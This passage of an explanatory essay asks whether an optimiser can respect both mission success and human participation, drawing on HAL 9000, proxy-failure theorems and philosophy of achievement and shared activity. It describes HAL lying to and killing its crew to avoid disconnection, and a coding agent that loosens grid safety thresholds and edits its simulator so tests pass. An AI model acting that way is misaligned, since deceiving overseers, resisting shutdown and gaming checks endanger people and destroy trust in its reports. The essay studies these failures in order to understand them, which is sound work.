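# Can mission success and human participation be specified as values that a pure optimiser would respect?

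## What does the question mean, and why is HAL 9000 the usual example?

In artificial intelligence (AI), specification means putting what people want into a form that a machine can act on. This is harder when people want more than one thing. The members of a polar expedition, for example, want ice cores, but they also want to drill the cores, study them and decide where to drill next. An AI system that plans the expedition only to collect ice cores may get more of them by leaving the members at home. The question is whether anyone can specify both the cores and the members' participation so that a machine that does nothing but maximise would respect both.

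The usual example of such a machine going wrong is HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and kills most of the crew. HAL shows what people fear, but is a rather poor illustration of how such a machine would go wrong. Explaining why requires a few terms.

### Objectives and what they leave out

An objective is the function that designers build or train an AI system to maximise. It can be very short. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Russell scores every backgammon position zero until the game ends, then gives a score between −192 and +192 that depends on who won and by how much.

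A pure optimiser is an idealised agent that picks whatever scores highest on its objective and gives no weight to anything else. Simple game-playing programs come close. The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes the most basic type, which gives fixed numerical weights to pieces gained or lost, their mobility and so on, and makes the move with the greatest total. It gives no weight to the opponent's feelings, even if the opponent is a child about to cry. The philosopher Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, imagines by contrast a human grandmaster who loses on purpose, to keep a promise or to spare a loved one humiliation. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, had no way to represent such reasons.

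Everything the grandmaster cares about is part of true utility, a function that ranks outcomes by everything people care about. Nobody can write that function down in full, so designers give the machine a simpler one, called the proxy. An attribute is a feature of the world that people care about, and an unmentioned attribute is one that counts in true utility but does not appear in the proxy. Conn (2016) gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*. The owner of a household robot asks it for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the owner's cat. The proxy included taste and protein, but the owner's attachment to the cat was an unmentioned attribute.

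The damage may not show at first. Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Initially, the owner presumably wants more bottles. Then the factory makes more than it can sell, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This is called proxy failure, where raising the proxy (here, productivity) eventually lowers true utility. A later theorem gives conditions under which this must happen.

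It also matters why people value a thing. Something has final value when it is valuable for its own sake (philosophers often say "intrinsic" value), and instrumental value when it is valuable because of what it leads to. In Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee, destruction is bad for the robot only because a destroyed robot can't fetch coffee. Similarly, someone who walks to the shop only to get milk loses nothing if a neighbour brings it, but someone who enjoys the walk loses something. A machine can take over an expedition member's work without loss if the work is valued only for the ice cores it produces, but if doing the work is also valued for its own sake, something is lost even when the machine delivers every core.

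### Good reasoning from a bad objective

Wiener gave the classic early statement of the problem in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May. He warned that if people cannot usefully interrupt a machine, because its action is too fast and too final for anyone to gather the facts and step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought human criticism would still be possible but might come long after it could help.

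In one of Wiener's examples, a machine learns strategy from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants. The machine may then produce a policy that wins under those rules but loses everything the country cares about, including its survival. Another example comes from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is paying £200 as consolation. Wiener attributed such outcomes to incomplete communication between a person and a machine about the purpose they are supposed to share. He returned to the theme in a 1964 book, which Brain Pickings quotes, describing a machine that people must ask the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it works.

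Russell (2014) later put the point in terms of variables in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that if a system's objective depends on only a few of the variables it optimises over, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those, nobody may want the solution. He compared this to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In Conn's article, Russell imagines a better machine replying to the king: "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" The comparison is apt because Midas did get his gold, and nothing malfunctioned.

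So a chain of reasoning can be logically sound, in the everyday sense of the phrase, and still end in disaster. Take a planner whose objective counts only an expedition's scientific results:

1. Choose the plan that produces the most results.
2. Crew members need food, heat, sleep and time to argue about the route.
3. The same supplies and hours would support more instruments, and the instruments would produce more results than the crew.
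4. Therefore choose a plan with fewer people, or with none.

The conclusion in line 4 follows, and lines 2 and 3 may well be true. The fault is in line 1, which is an instruction and so neither true nor false. Checking the planner's facts will therefore never reveal the fault. Making the planner cleverer won't reveal it either, because a cleverer planner reaches line 4 sooner or finds a more thorough way to carry it out.

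This results from optimisation rather than vague wording. *Edge instantiation*, an article on how optimisers arrive at extremes, considers an objective of producing as many smiles as possible. The best solution is to make the smiling faces as tiny as possible, because that leaves room for more of them. A machine that picked at random from everything the word "smile" might cover would only occasionally choose something so strange, whereas an optimiser would do so systematically. Russell adds that AI research has had little to offer against this because, like economics and statistics, it has mostly studied how to achieve objectives and taken the objectives themselves as given.

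### HAL in the film and in the novels

In the film, the spacecraft *Discovery* is on its way to Jupiter with five astronauts, three of them in hibernation. HAL predicts that a unit in the communications antenna will fail, but the two waking astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, who reads their lips through the window. HAL then uses a pod to kill Poole outside the ship. While Bowman is out trying to rescue Poole, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back in. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," HAL tells him. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one. A recorded briefing then reveals that the ship was sent because an alien object buried on the Moon had sent a radio signal towards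 Jupiter.

The popular reading takes HAL's line about the mission at face value. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) calls HAL chilling because it "followed its mission logic to the point of killing the crew", and an essay in Reactor describes HAL as having no true morality, "only a reward function". Comparisons between HAL and real AI systems are now common. The American's *HAL Revisited* sets HAL beside a warning from the head of the AI company Anthropic that some new systems may soon be able to elude human control. Dennett's essay first appeared in the 1990s in *HAL's Legacy*, a book about HAL's influence on the people who design intelligent machines.

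But the film leaves HAL's motive open, and the story's two creators explained it differently. Kubrick told an interviewer in 1969 that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility, according to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel while he and Kubrick were developing the film, blamed HAL's orders. HAL's basic purpose was to report information accurately and in full, but its superiors ordered it to hide the mission's real aim from Bowman and Poole.

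In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, Ower traces the consequences of this in the novel. HAL develops something like guilt, which fixes on the radio link with Earth. When it tries to cut the link, it has to tell outright lies, which makes the strain worse. It murders Poole to cover up its interference with the antenna, and when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, it panics and tries to kill everyone else. Nobody had told HAL that disconnection was reversible. Clarke's 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, gives the killings a tidier logic, in which HAL could keep the secret without having to lie to anyone if the crew were dead.

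In a clean case of an omitted value, the objective is consistent, nothing malfunctions, and people lose their place only because keeping them uses resources and adds nothing to the score. None of these accounts fits that description. Clarke's HAL malfunctions because its orders conflict, and that fault needs a different repair from an omitted value. On Clarke's account, Mission Control could probably have saved the crew by letting HAL tell them the truth. That would not help with the expedition planner, which has no conflicting orders, only an objective with a missing term. Some of the real systems that Brookings calls HAL-like, such as a video recommender that maximised engagement, fit the pattern of an omitted value better than HAL does.

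HAL's fear of disconnection is less of a problem for the popular reading than it looks. Russell's coffee robot would avoid destruction without feeling any fear, and Dennett allows that HAL may have believed its disconnection would put the whole mission at risk. If so, HAL's survival had instrumental value for the mission, and a pure optimiser might kill to protect it. Even then, HAL kills the astronauts because they have become a threat, whereas a pure optimiser can eliminate an attribute that its objective doesn't mention even when that attribute threatens nothing.

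Two details fit the omission pattern more closely. In the novel, HAL plans to follow its orders for the ultimate emergency and continue the mission "unhindered, and alone", so someone on Earth had already written instructions under which the mission could continue, and presumably succeed, without people. *The Steam Hammer* quotes a milder example from the script, in a scene that differs from the finished film. Bowman intends to revive the sleeping crew because the antenna needs replacing. HAL says it can handle the whole thing itself, and when Bowman insists on doing the job, HAL replies, "I suggest you leave it to me." One such offer hurts nobody, but if HAL repeated it throughout the voyage and the astronauts always accepted, they would become passengers.

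### Whose success?

Whether the mission would have succeeded if HAL had finished it alone depends on what "success" means. It would have succeeded if the aim was for the instruments to reach their destination and the data to reach Earth, but not if the aim was for human beings to go and find out, however good the data. People often use the word without distinguishing these meanings because, until recently, most undertakings produced no result unless people achieved it. But a result can occur without the achievement, as when a helicopter sets a climbing party down on a summit and they reach the top without climbing the mountain.

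Mission success means reaching the stated result of an undertaking, whoever does the work. Participation means people doing a real part of the work and deciding its course. Being on board or receiving the results afterwards is not enough, so a machine could keep every astronaut safe, comfortable and well informed without letting them participate. The difference may not be visible in the outcome. Two expeditions can end with the same cores in the same freezer and everyone safely home, but have different histories, where a history is the whole sequence of states and actions, including who did what.

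A small example makes these ideas exact enough to calculate with. A crewed expedition has two attributes: m, its scientific results, and p, the crew's participation. True utility is m + p. Fuel, power and working hours are limited, and the limit takes the form

m² + p² ≤ 100,

with neither attribute able to fall below 0. Because of the squares, each further unit of results uses up more of the budget than the unit before it, and the same holds for participation. The expedition starts at m = 6, p = 6, which leaves part of the budget unspent.

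The numbers are invented. Adding m and p is also a choice. It treats a unit of results as worth exactly a unit of participation, so enough of one makes up for a loss of the other. Someone who thinks participation has final value might not accept that rate of exchange, or any rate. If the expedition's planner receives only m as its objective, m is the proxy and p is the unmentioned attribute.

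## Why does an optimiser drive out what its objective leaves out?

A planner that maximises only the expedition's results ends at m = 10 and p = 0, where the crew do none of the work and make none of the decisions, though nobody told it to exclude them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the same thing happens to any attribute an objective leaves out, if that attribute uses resources that could go elsewhere. They also give a condition under which the damage has no limit.

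### The model

In their model, a person wants to improve the world but can act on it only through a robot. A list of numbers describes the state of the world, one for each attribute the person cares about. True utility depends on all of these attributes and increases whenever one increases and the others stay the same.

Resources are limited, so not every state is possible. A cost function C measures what a state uses up, and a state is feasible only if C is at most 0. For the expedition, C is m² + p² − 100. C increases with every attribute, so more of anything people care about uses more resources. Each attribute also has a lower bound, which is 0 for both results and participation.

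The person gives the robot a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. The person wants every attribute the proxy does include, and the proxy rises with each of them. The robot then moves the world from one feasible state to another so that the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route, so their results hold for any method of optimisation but don't show how long optimisation takes.

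Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises, true utility climbs for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes. The expedition is a smaller version of this example.

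### Why nothing is left over

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the expedition settled in a state where the crew still had some participation, say p = 1. The budget then allows m = √99, or about 9.95. Removing that last unit of participation frees the part of the budget it used, and the planner can put that part into results, raising m to 10. This raises the proxy, which depends on m and not on p. So the state with p = 1 didn't have the highest possible proxy value, and a pure optimiser wouldn't have settled there. The same argument works for any amount of participation above 0 and any proxy that omits it.

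In this last exchange, the crew lose a whole unit of participation and the expedition gains 0.05 units of results. This is a terrible trade, but the planner makes it because its objective includes the small gain and omits the loss.

Russell observed that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which it always pushes them to their lowest values. The theorem doesn't show that this causes harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the attributes at their lower bounds might matter very little.

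### The expedition from two starting points

The expedition starts by using 72 of its 100 budgeted units. Suppose the planner first uses the other 28 for results, then starts taking resources from the crew.

| Stage | Results (m) | Participation (p) | True utility (m + p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Budget fully spent | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Resources move from crew to results | 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 |
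| | 9.17 | 4 | 13.17 |
| | 9.54 | 3 | 12.54 |
| | 9.80 | 2 | 11.80 |
| | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy, m, rises in every row. True utility rises to 14, close to the budget's maximum of 14.14 (where m and p are both about 7.07), and then falls. It drops below its starting value when p is about 2.3 and finishes at 10. Someone who checked the planner only after its first step would conclude that it was working very well.

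If the expedition instead starts in a poorer state, at m = 4 and p = 4, its true utility is 8. The planner reaches the same end state as before, because that state depends on the budget and the proxy but not on the start. True utility is again 10, which is now a gain of 2. The incomplete objective has left this expedition better off than it would have been with no planner, although much worse off than it could have been. The crew have lost all their participation, but if true utility really is m + p, the result is still a gain, so leaving a value out of the objective doesn't always do harm.

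### When the damage has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation u-costly if it eventually brings true utility down to a level u or lower. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this can happen for every u, however low.

The condition concerns the set of states that the budget allows and that have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. This set must be compact for every u, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, optimisation will be u-costly as long as the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

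The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Because the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound permits, the robot can then lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in such states. For the other direction of the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a set that isn't compact and construct a proxy and a route along which the proxy rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

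The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has an example that shows how much depends on the lower bound. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. The constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and neither attribute can fall below 0. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Now change the example so that beauty can fall to −10. Happiness creeps up to only about 4.32, while true utility drops to about −5.7. Each further cut to beauty frees a smaller scrap of the budget than the cut before, but it always frees something, so the optimiser always makes it.

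The expedition can't go wrong in quite this way. Its budget uses squares, so a negative amount of participation would use as much of the budget as a positive one, and the planner would stop at p = 0 even if p could go lower. (The recommendation example has the same kind of budget, so it satisfies Theorem 2's assumption that raising any attribute uses more of the budget only while the attributes stay above 0.) This happens to match common sense, since a crew can't do less than none of the work. Pain may have no such limit, so leaving the crew's suffering out of the objective could do far more damage than leaving out their participation.

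Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile no matter how many times it is repeated. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser can swap each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising y alone also maximises true utility.

Overoptimisation requires trades between attributes that at first raise true utility and later lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the change in true utility for each unit of budget allocated to it. For the expedition, the sensitivity of results is 1/(2m) and the sensitivity of participation is 1/(2p), so each attribute adds less utility per unit of budget as it grows. When p has fallen to 1, a unit of budget would add about ten times as much utility if it went to participation instead of results, but the planner still allocates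 it to results.

They show that declining sensitivities lead to compactness if, among other things, utility and cost are both additively separable, meaning that what each attribute adds to the total doesn't depend on how much there is of the others. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference where the paper first appeared, found the work correct but called separability "an incredibly strong assumption". In the published version, Theorems 1 and 2 don't need it. The objection still matters for participation, because results may be worth more to people who helped achieve them, and then the value of mission success depends on how much people participate.

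### Neth's two replacements for compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for proxy failure. In one respect it is too weak, since it doesn't show that anything bad will happen given the lower bounds that actually exist. If the world of happiness and beauty starts at x = 2 and y = 2, its true utility is 4, and maximising happiness raises it slightly, to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −1, maximising happiness would lower true utility to about 3.3. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why true utility falls only in the second.

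In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a floor. If every state is worth at least some minimum, then the set of feasible states worth at least that minimum includes all the feasible states. That set stretches to infinity, since lowering an attribute never breaks the budget. But proxy failure can still occur when utility has a floor. Neth applies a sigmoid to x + y, an S-shaped function that keeps the states in the same order but squeezes their values between 0 and 1. The best state still has x and y both at about 3.32, and the optimiser still ends up in a corner, yet compactness now fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

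Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

By Theorem 1, every attribute the proxy leaves out falls to its lower bound, so Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance implies that maximising it leaves people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing.

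The expedition satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point, because its best state has p at about 7.07. Actual Balance depends on the starting point. It holds from m = 6 and p = 6, because that start is worth 12 and no state without participation is worth more than 10. It fails from m = 4 and p = 4, because that start is worth only 8. Both results are right, whereas compactness gives the same result for both starting points.

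Neth gives reasons to expect both conditions to hold in real life. The argument for Minimal Balance is an analogy with bargaining, in which each attribute is a person arguing for a share of a fixed budget. The best settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone who was missing from the room. For Actual Balance, Neth appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should tear down a fence before finding out why someone put it up. The present state of the world is far from ideal, but there is some reason for the way things are, and people who can't measure everything that matters should be wary of changing the world radically.

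These are reasons to expect balance often, but they don't settle any particular case. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming what the proof is meant to show. Given that optimisation will drive participation to zero, saying that every state without participation is worse than the present one is nearly the same as saying that optimisation will make things worse. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on a judgement about value.

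In the expedition, whether the planner makes things worse depends on that judgement. Suppose a unit of results is worth w units of participation, so that true utility is wm + p. The usual start is then worth 6w + 6 and the planner's final state is worth 10w, so the start is better only if w is less than 1.5. If the expedition were looking for a cure for a plague, w might be far higher, and removing the crew would be better than leaving things as they were. Minimal Balance would still hold, because the best plan always includes some participation. But it can hold even when ignoring the crew loses very little. With w = 10, the best plan has p at only about 1 and a true utility of about 100.5, compared with 100 for the planner that ignores the crew.

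An advantage of both conditions is that, unlike compactness, they don't depend on the exact utilities. The sigmoid example shows that compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks every state in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on the order, and Minimal Balance only on which states rank highest. This suits participation well. Someone who rejects any rate of exchange between ice cores and taking part can still judge that the expedition as it stands is better than any expedition in which the crew take no part, and Actual Balance requires only that judgement.

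### What a proxy costs

People use proxies because measuring everything is hard, so it helps to know how much true utility is lost by maximising a proxy. Neth defines two measures. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. For the expedition, this is 14.14 − 10 = 4.14. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. From the usual start it is 12 − 10 = 2. From the poorer start it is 8 − 10 = −2, which means that maximising the proxy increases true utility by 2.

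Ideal proxy loss is the most utility that designers should give up to get a complete specification. If finding and maximising the true utility function would use up less than 4.14 units, they should do it. The figure is the same for both starting points, so even the poorer expedition, which gained from an incomplete objective, should have given up that much to get a complete one. Unlike the balance conditions, though, these measures need utility numbers whose sizes are meaningful, and a person who rejects the exchange rate can't use them.

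A harder problem is that we may be unable to obtain the true utility function, whatever resources we spend on it. Neth calls a utility function broad if it is sensitive to many features of the world and narrow if it is sensitive to only a few, such as money. A broad function may capture what people value but is too complicated to use, and maximising a narrow one leads to proxy failure. People who apply decision theory to real problems are therefore left with narrow functions, which they shouldn't maximise for long.

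In the expedition example, m + p covers everything people care about only because the example stipulates that they care about two things. Real crew members also care about keeping their fingers and getting home for a daughter's birthday. Adding participation to a real planner's objective would make the objective less narrow, but it would still be a proxy.

Neth considers the reply that decision theory does not require anyone to write down a utility function. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, such as preferring a to c whenever it prefers a to b and b to c, then the agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. But the axioms put few limits on which function that is, so, as Neth points out, an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

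### How soon does the harm arrive?

Both theorems concern the long run, and Neth concedes that the model has no implications for how quickly an optimiser reaches its final state. In the table above, everything the planner did helped the expedition until the budget ran out, and the expedition was still better off than at the start when p had fallen to 3. If someone had stopped the planner at m = 8 and p = 6, the expedition would have had 14 of a possible 14.14. One strategy Neth discusses is to let a system maximise its proxy until things start getting worse and then switch it off.

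Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that has no list of attributes. An agent chooses a policy, the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and a proxy reward scores the outcome. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without any information about its surroundings or about what people want will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may do far more harm by rearranging the world into something nobody would recognise.

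Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about people's real preferences the proxy must contain to keep a very capable agent above a safety threshold between these two levels. The minimum grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. It also grows as individual outcomes become harder to attain, because the designer then has to specify many alternatives in case the preferred one is impossible. They conclude that the amount is impractically large. But they also prove that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on uninformed behaviour as long as the agent pursues it with limited power. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

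Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would struggle to get any of its changes accepted. The theorem behind this argument makes the demanding assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the designer's task is probably still unmanageable.

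So moderate optimisation may be fine, but it is hard to know when to stop. The turning point in the expedition's table is easy to find only because the table has a column for true utility, which real designers don't have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews recent mathematical work on where such turning points occur. That work compares how common extreme values of the real goal are with how common extreme gaps between the proxy and the goal are. If extreme values of the goal are more common, pushing the proxy higher keeps helping. As extreme gaps become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring options are mostly those whose scores are badly wrong.

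Nobody can work out in advance which case applies, because that would require writing the real goal in mathematical form. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their view rests on a judgement about how many ways a proxy can go wrong, and the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of probability distributions.

Watching for a decline doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Neth notes that the effects of optimisation can arrive late and that true utility can fall for unrelated reasons. Both problems seem to make a decline in participation especially easy to misread. If a planner takes over the crew's jobs one at a time, each handover is a small convenience, and by the time the crew feel useless, they may blame the long winter.

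The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes, whereas people can revise an objective when they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy can help, as can freezing the attributes it omits, but both remedies require a lot of information about what the designers left out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective can also do harm even if it includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly. They prove that such objectives exist, but not that they are likely.

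### When does participation compete with success?

For a mission and its crew, the most important assumption in the model is that every attribute uses some of a shared budget. If participation used none of this budget, the proof of Theorem 1 would fail, because removing participation would free nothing for results. The planner would then have no reason either to remove the crew from the work or to keep them in it.

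Participation may also help to produce results. Crew members repair instruments and notice things that nobody programmed a sensor to look for. To include this, change the example so that the budget covers equipment, e, and participation, with e² + p² ≤ 100, and let results be

m = e + p/2.

A planner that maximises m now chooses p at about 4.47 instead of 0, a large improvement even though participation is not in its objective. But true utility is still m + p, which is highest when p is about 8.32. The crew get a little over half the participation they would have under the complete objective, because the planner gives them only as much as serves the results. A planner that values participation only as a means to results will also cut it as the crew become less useful. If better robots reduce the crew's contribution from 0.5 to 0.1 units of results per unit of participation, the planner cuts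 p to about 1.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would not stay useful to a superintelligence for long. People are symmetrical, but a superintelligence that valued symmetry could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically, so it would have no reason to keep them. The same goes for truth and beauty. The essay claims that happy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

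Its comparison with egg farming is the most relevant part for participation. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way of making eggs. But farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept the hens in extremely unpleasant conditions and bred them to lay faster. Being useful kept the hens in existence but didn't get them a decent life. Similarly, a planner might need the crew's labour but not their opinions, so the crew could remain useful and very busy while losing all say in where the expedition goes.

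The essay argues from examples and assumes a machine that can rearrange matter in almost any way. Its conclusion is much weaker for ordinary systems. A planner that can't build a repair robot has to bring along a person who can make repairs, and if that person works better after helping to choose the route, the planner has a reason to let them help.

This sort of dependence may be why leaving participation out of an objective has seemed harmless for so long. While expeditions needed people, results and participation tended to rise together, so a sponsor who paid only for results got participation as well. Neth warns that such correlations are fragile and may vanish under optimisation. Theorem 1 suggests how this could happen here. Once a machine can do the work with fewer resources than the crew need, maximising results means taking those resources away from the crew, and the sponsor no longer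 gets participation.

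## Is taking part valuable in itself, or only for what it brings about?

The case for replacing the crew with a machine is weaker if their participation is valuable for its own sake. Several arguments that participation has this value start from an example in which people get everything they wanted except doing it themselves.

### Doing things and having the experience of doing them

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks whether we should plug in for life, and he expects us to refuse.

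Nozick gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Only the first reason bears on the expedition. Nozick adds that we sometimes want an experience only because we first want to do the thing itself. He then asks why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but doesn't answer.

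Nozick's "result machine" is a better test of whether participation matters in itself than his experience machine, because a person in the experience machine gives up producing results as well as taking part. The result machine produces in the world whatever its user would have produced, and adds to any joint activity whatever the user would have added. Suppose a glaciologist stays at home and sends a result machine on the expedition. It finds the layer of volcanic ash that she would have found, and sways the argument about the route just as she would have. If she has still lost something, it must be something other than her effect on the world.

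She may have lost only the pleasure of finding the ash. We can test this by also connecting her to the experience machine, so that she feels exactly what she would have felt on the ice. The cores and her feelings are then the same, and the only difference is that she didn't find the ash. Anyone who thinks she is still worse off believes that participation has final value.

Nozick thought she would be. These machines disturbed him because they live our lives for us. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he went further and claimed that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. He meant a connection that includes exploring and changing the world, and he thought we also want our own free choosing to be real.

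### Games and achievements

The philosopher Bernard Suits suggested something like an answer to Nozick's question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a book about games. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but would gain nothing by carrying it there. Suits separated the state a player aims at, which anyone can describe without mentioning the game, from winning, which means reaching that state by the permitted means. A robot that drops the ball in the hole reaches the state but spoils the game. The rules forbid the most efficient means, and players accept this because the activity would otherwise be impossible. He defined playing a game in short as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

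Most expeditions aren't games, since the obstacles are real and people want the cores. But Suits thought useful work could turn into a game. He imagined a utopia in which everyone can have anything on demand. Someone who builds a house by hand there is playing a game, because they have chosen an inefficient method for the sake of the activity. Suits's main character thinks such games would be the only thing left worth doing, but worries that most people couldn't bear a life in which nothing they did was useful.

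This worry complicates the case for final value. If crew members value drilling partly because somebody needs the cores, a machine that could easily get the cores removes some of that value, even if nobody uses the machine.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) covers both useful and useless efforts. On her account, an achievement has a process and a product. The process must be difficult, and the person must bring about the product competently, which requires some understanding of what they are doing, so a lucky success doesn't count. Difficulty, which engineers normally try to reduce, is part of what makes the activity valuable. A machine that makes every task easy could therefore remove the achievement while leaving the crew formally in charge. One problem with the account is that it seems to imply that a planner should make work harder on purpose, for example by hiding a drill, which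 few crew members would welcome.

### Goods that people can only produce together

Suits's and Bradford's accounts could both describe a solo climber. A crew may also have what the legal philosopher Denise Réaume called a participatory good. Nobody can enjoy such a good, like a friendship, a team game or a convivial party, unless other people enjoy it too, and people produce it as they enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* contrasts these goods with clean air, which is good for each person who breathes it whether or not it is good for anyone else.

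Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, takes a stricter view, on which the joint activity is itself the good and is valuable even if nothing else of value comes of it. He notes that many joint activities don't have this kind of value, and he offers no general theory of which ones do. So it takes a further judgement to say that a polar crew's work qualifies. Arguing over dinner about tomorrow's route seems a good candidate, unlike unloading crates.

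If some of the crew's work is a participatory good, a planner can't supply that good for them, though it can bring them cores, soup and a warm hut. It can't simply order them to work together either. Some participatory goods exist only if people take part willingly, and Morauta sets out an argument that nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily. A planner that forced the crew to cooperate to raise its participation score would destroy part of what the score was meant to count. Réaume's proposal about rights suggests a more modest role for the planner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a group can demand that outsiders not interfere with its participatory good, and perhaps that they provide resources for it, but it can't conscript reluctant members.

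Ordinary behaviour provides some evidence that people value goods of this kind. Someone who wants a political campaign to succeed would often do better to stay at home and let others do the work, yet many people join in. *Relational Goods and Overcoming Barriers to Collective Action* (Uhlaner, 2015) explains this partly by goods that people can enjoy only with particular others, within a relationship that all of them accept. This evidence doesn't depend on reactions to a thought experiment, but people may also join out of duty, or because their friends would notice if they didn't.

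*Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), by the philosopher Michael Bratman, distinguishes working together from merely working side by side. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and wants the other's intention to help bring this about. Their plans must be compatible, so one can't insist on red while the other insists on blue. They adjust to each other's work, help when necessary, and know all this about each other. Bratman contrasts this with a gangster who intends that he and another man go to New York together, and throws him into the boot of his car to make it happen. They both arrive, but they haven't shared the activity. A planner that delivered a sedated crew to the Pole would be doing much the same. Bratman had small groups of equals in mind, so his account fits a ship with a captain less well. It also isn't a theory of value, since bank robbers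 can meet all its conditions.

### What counts as taking part

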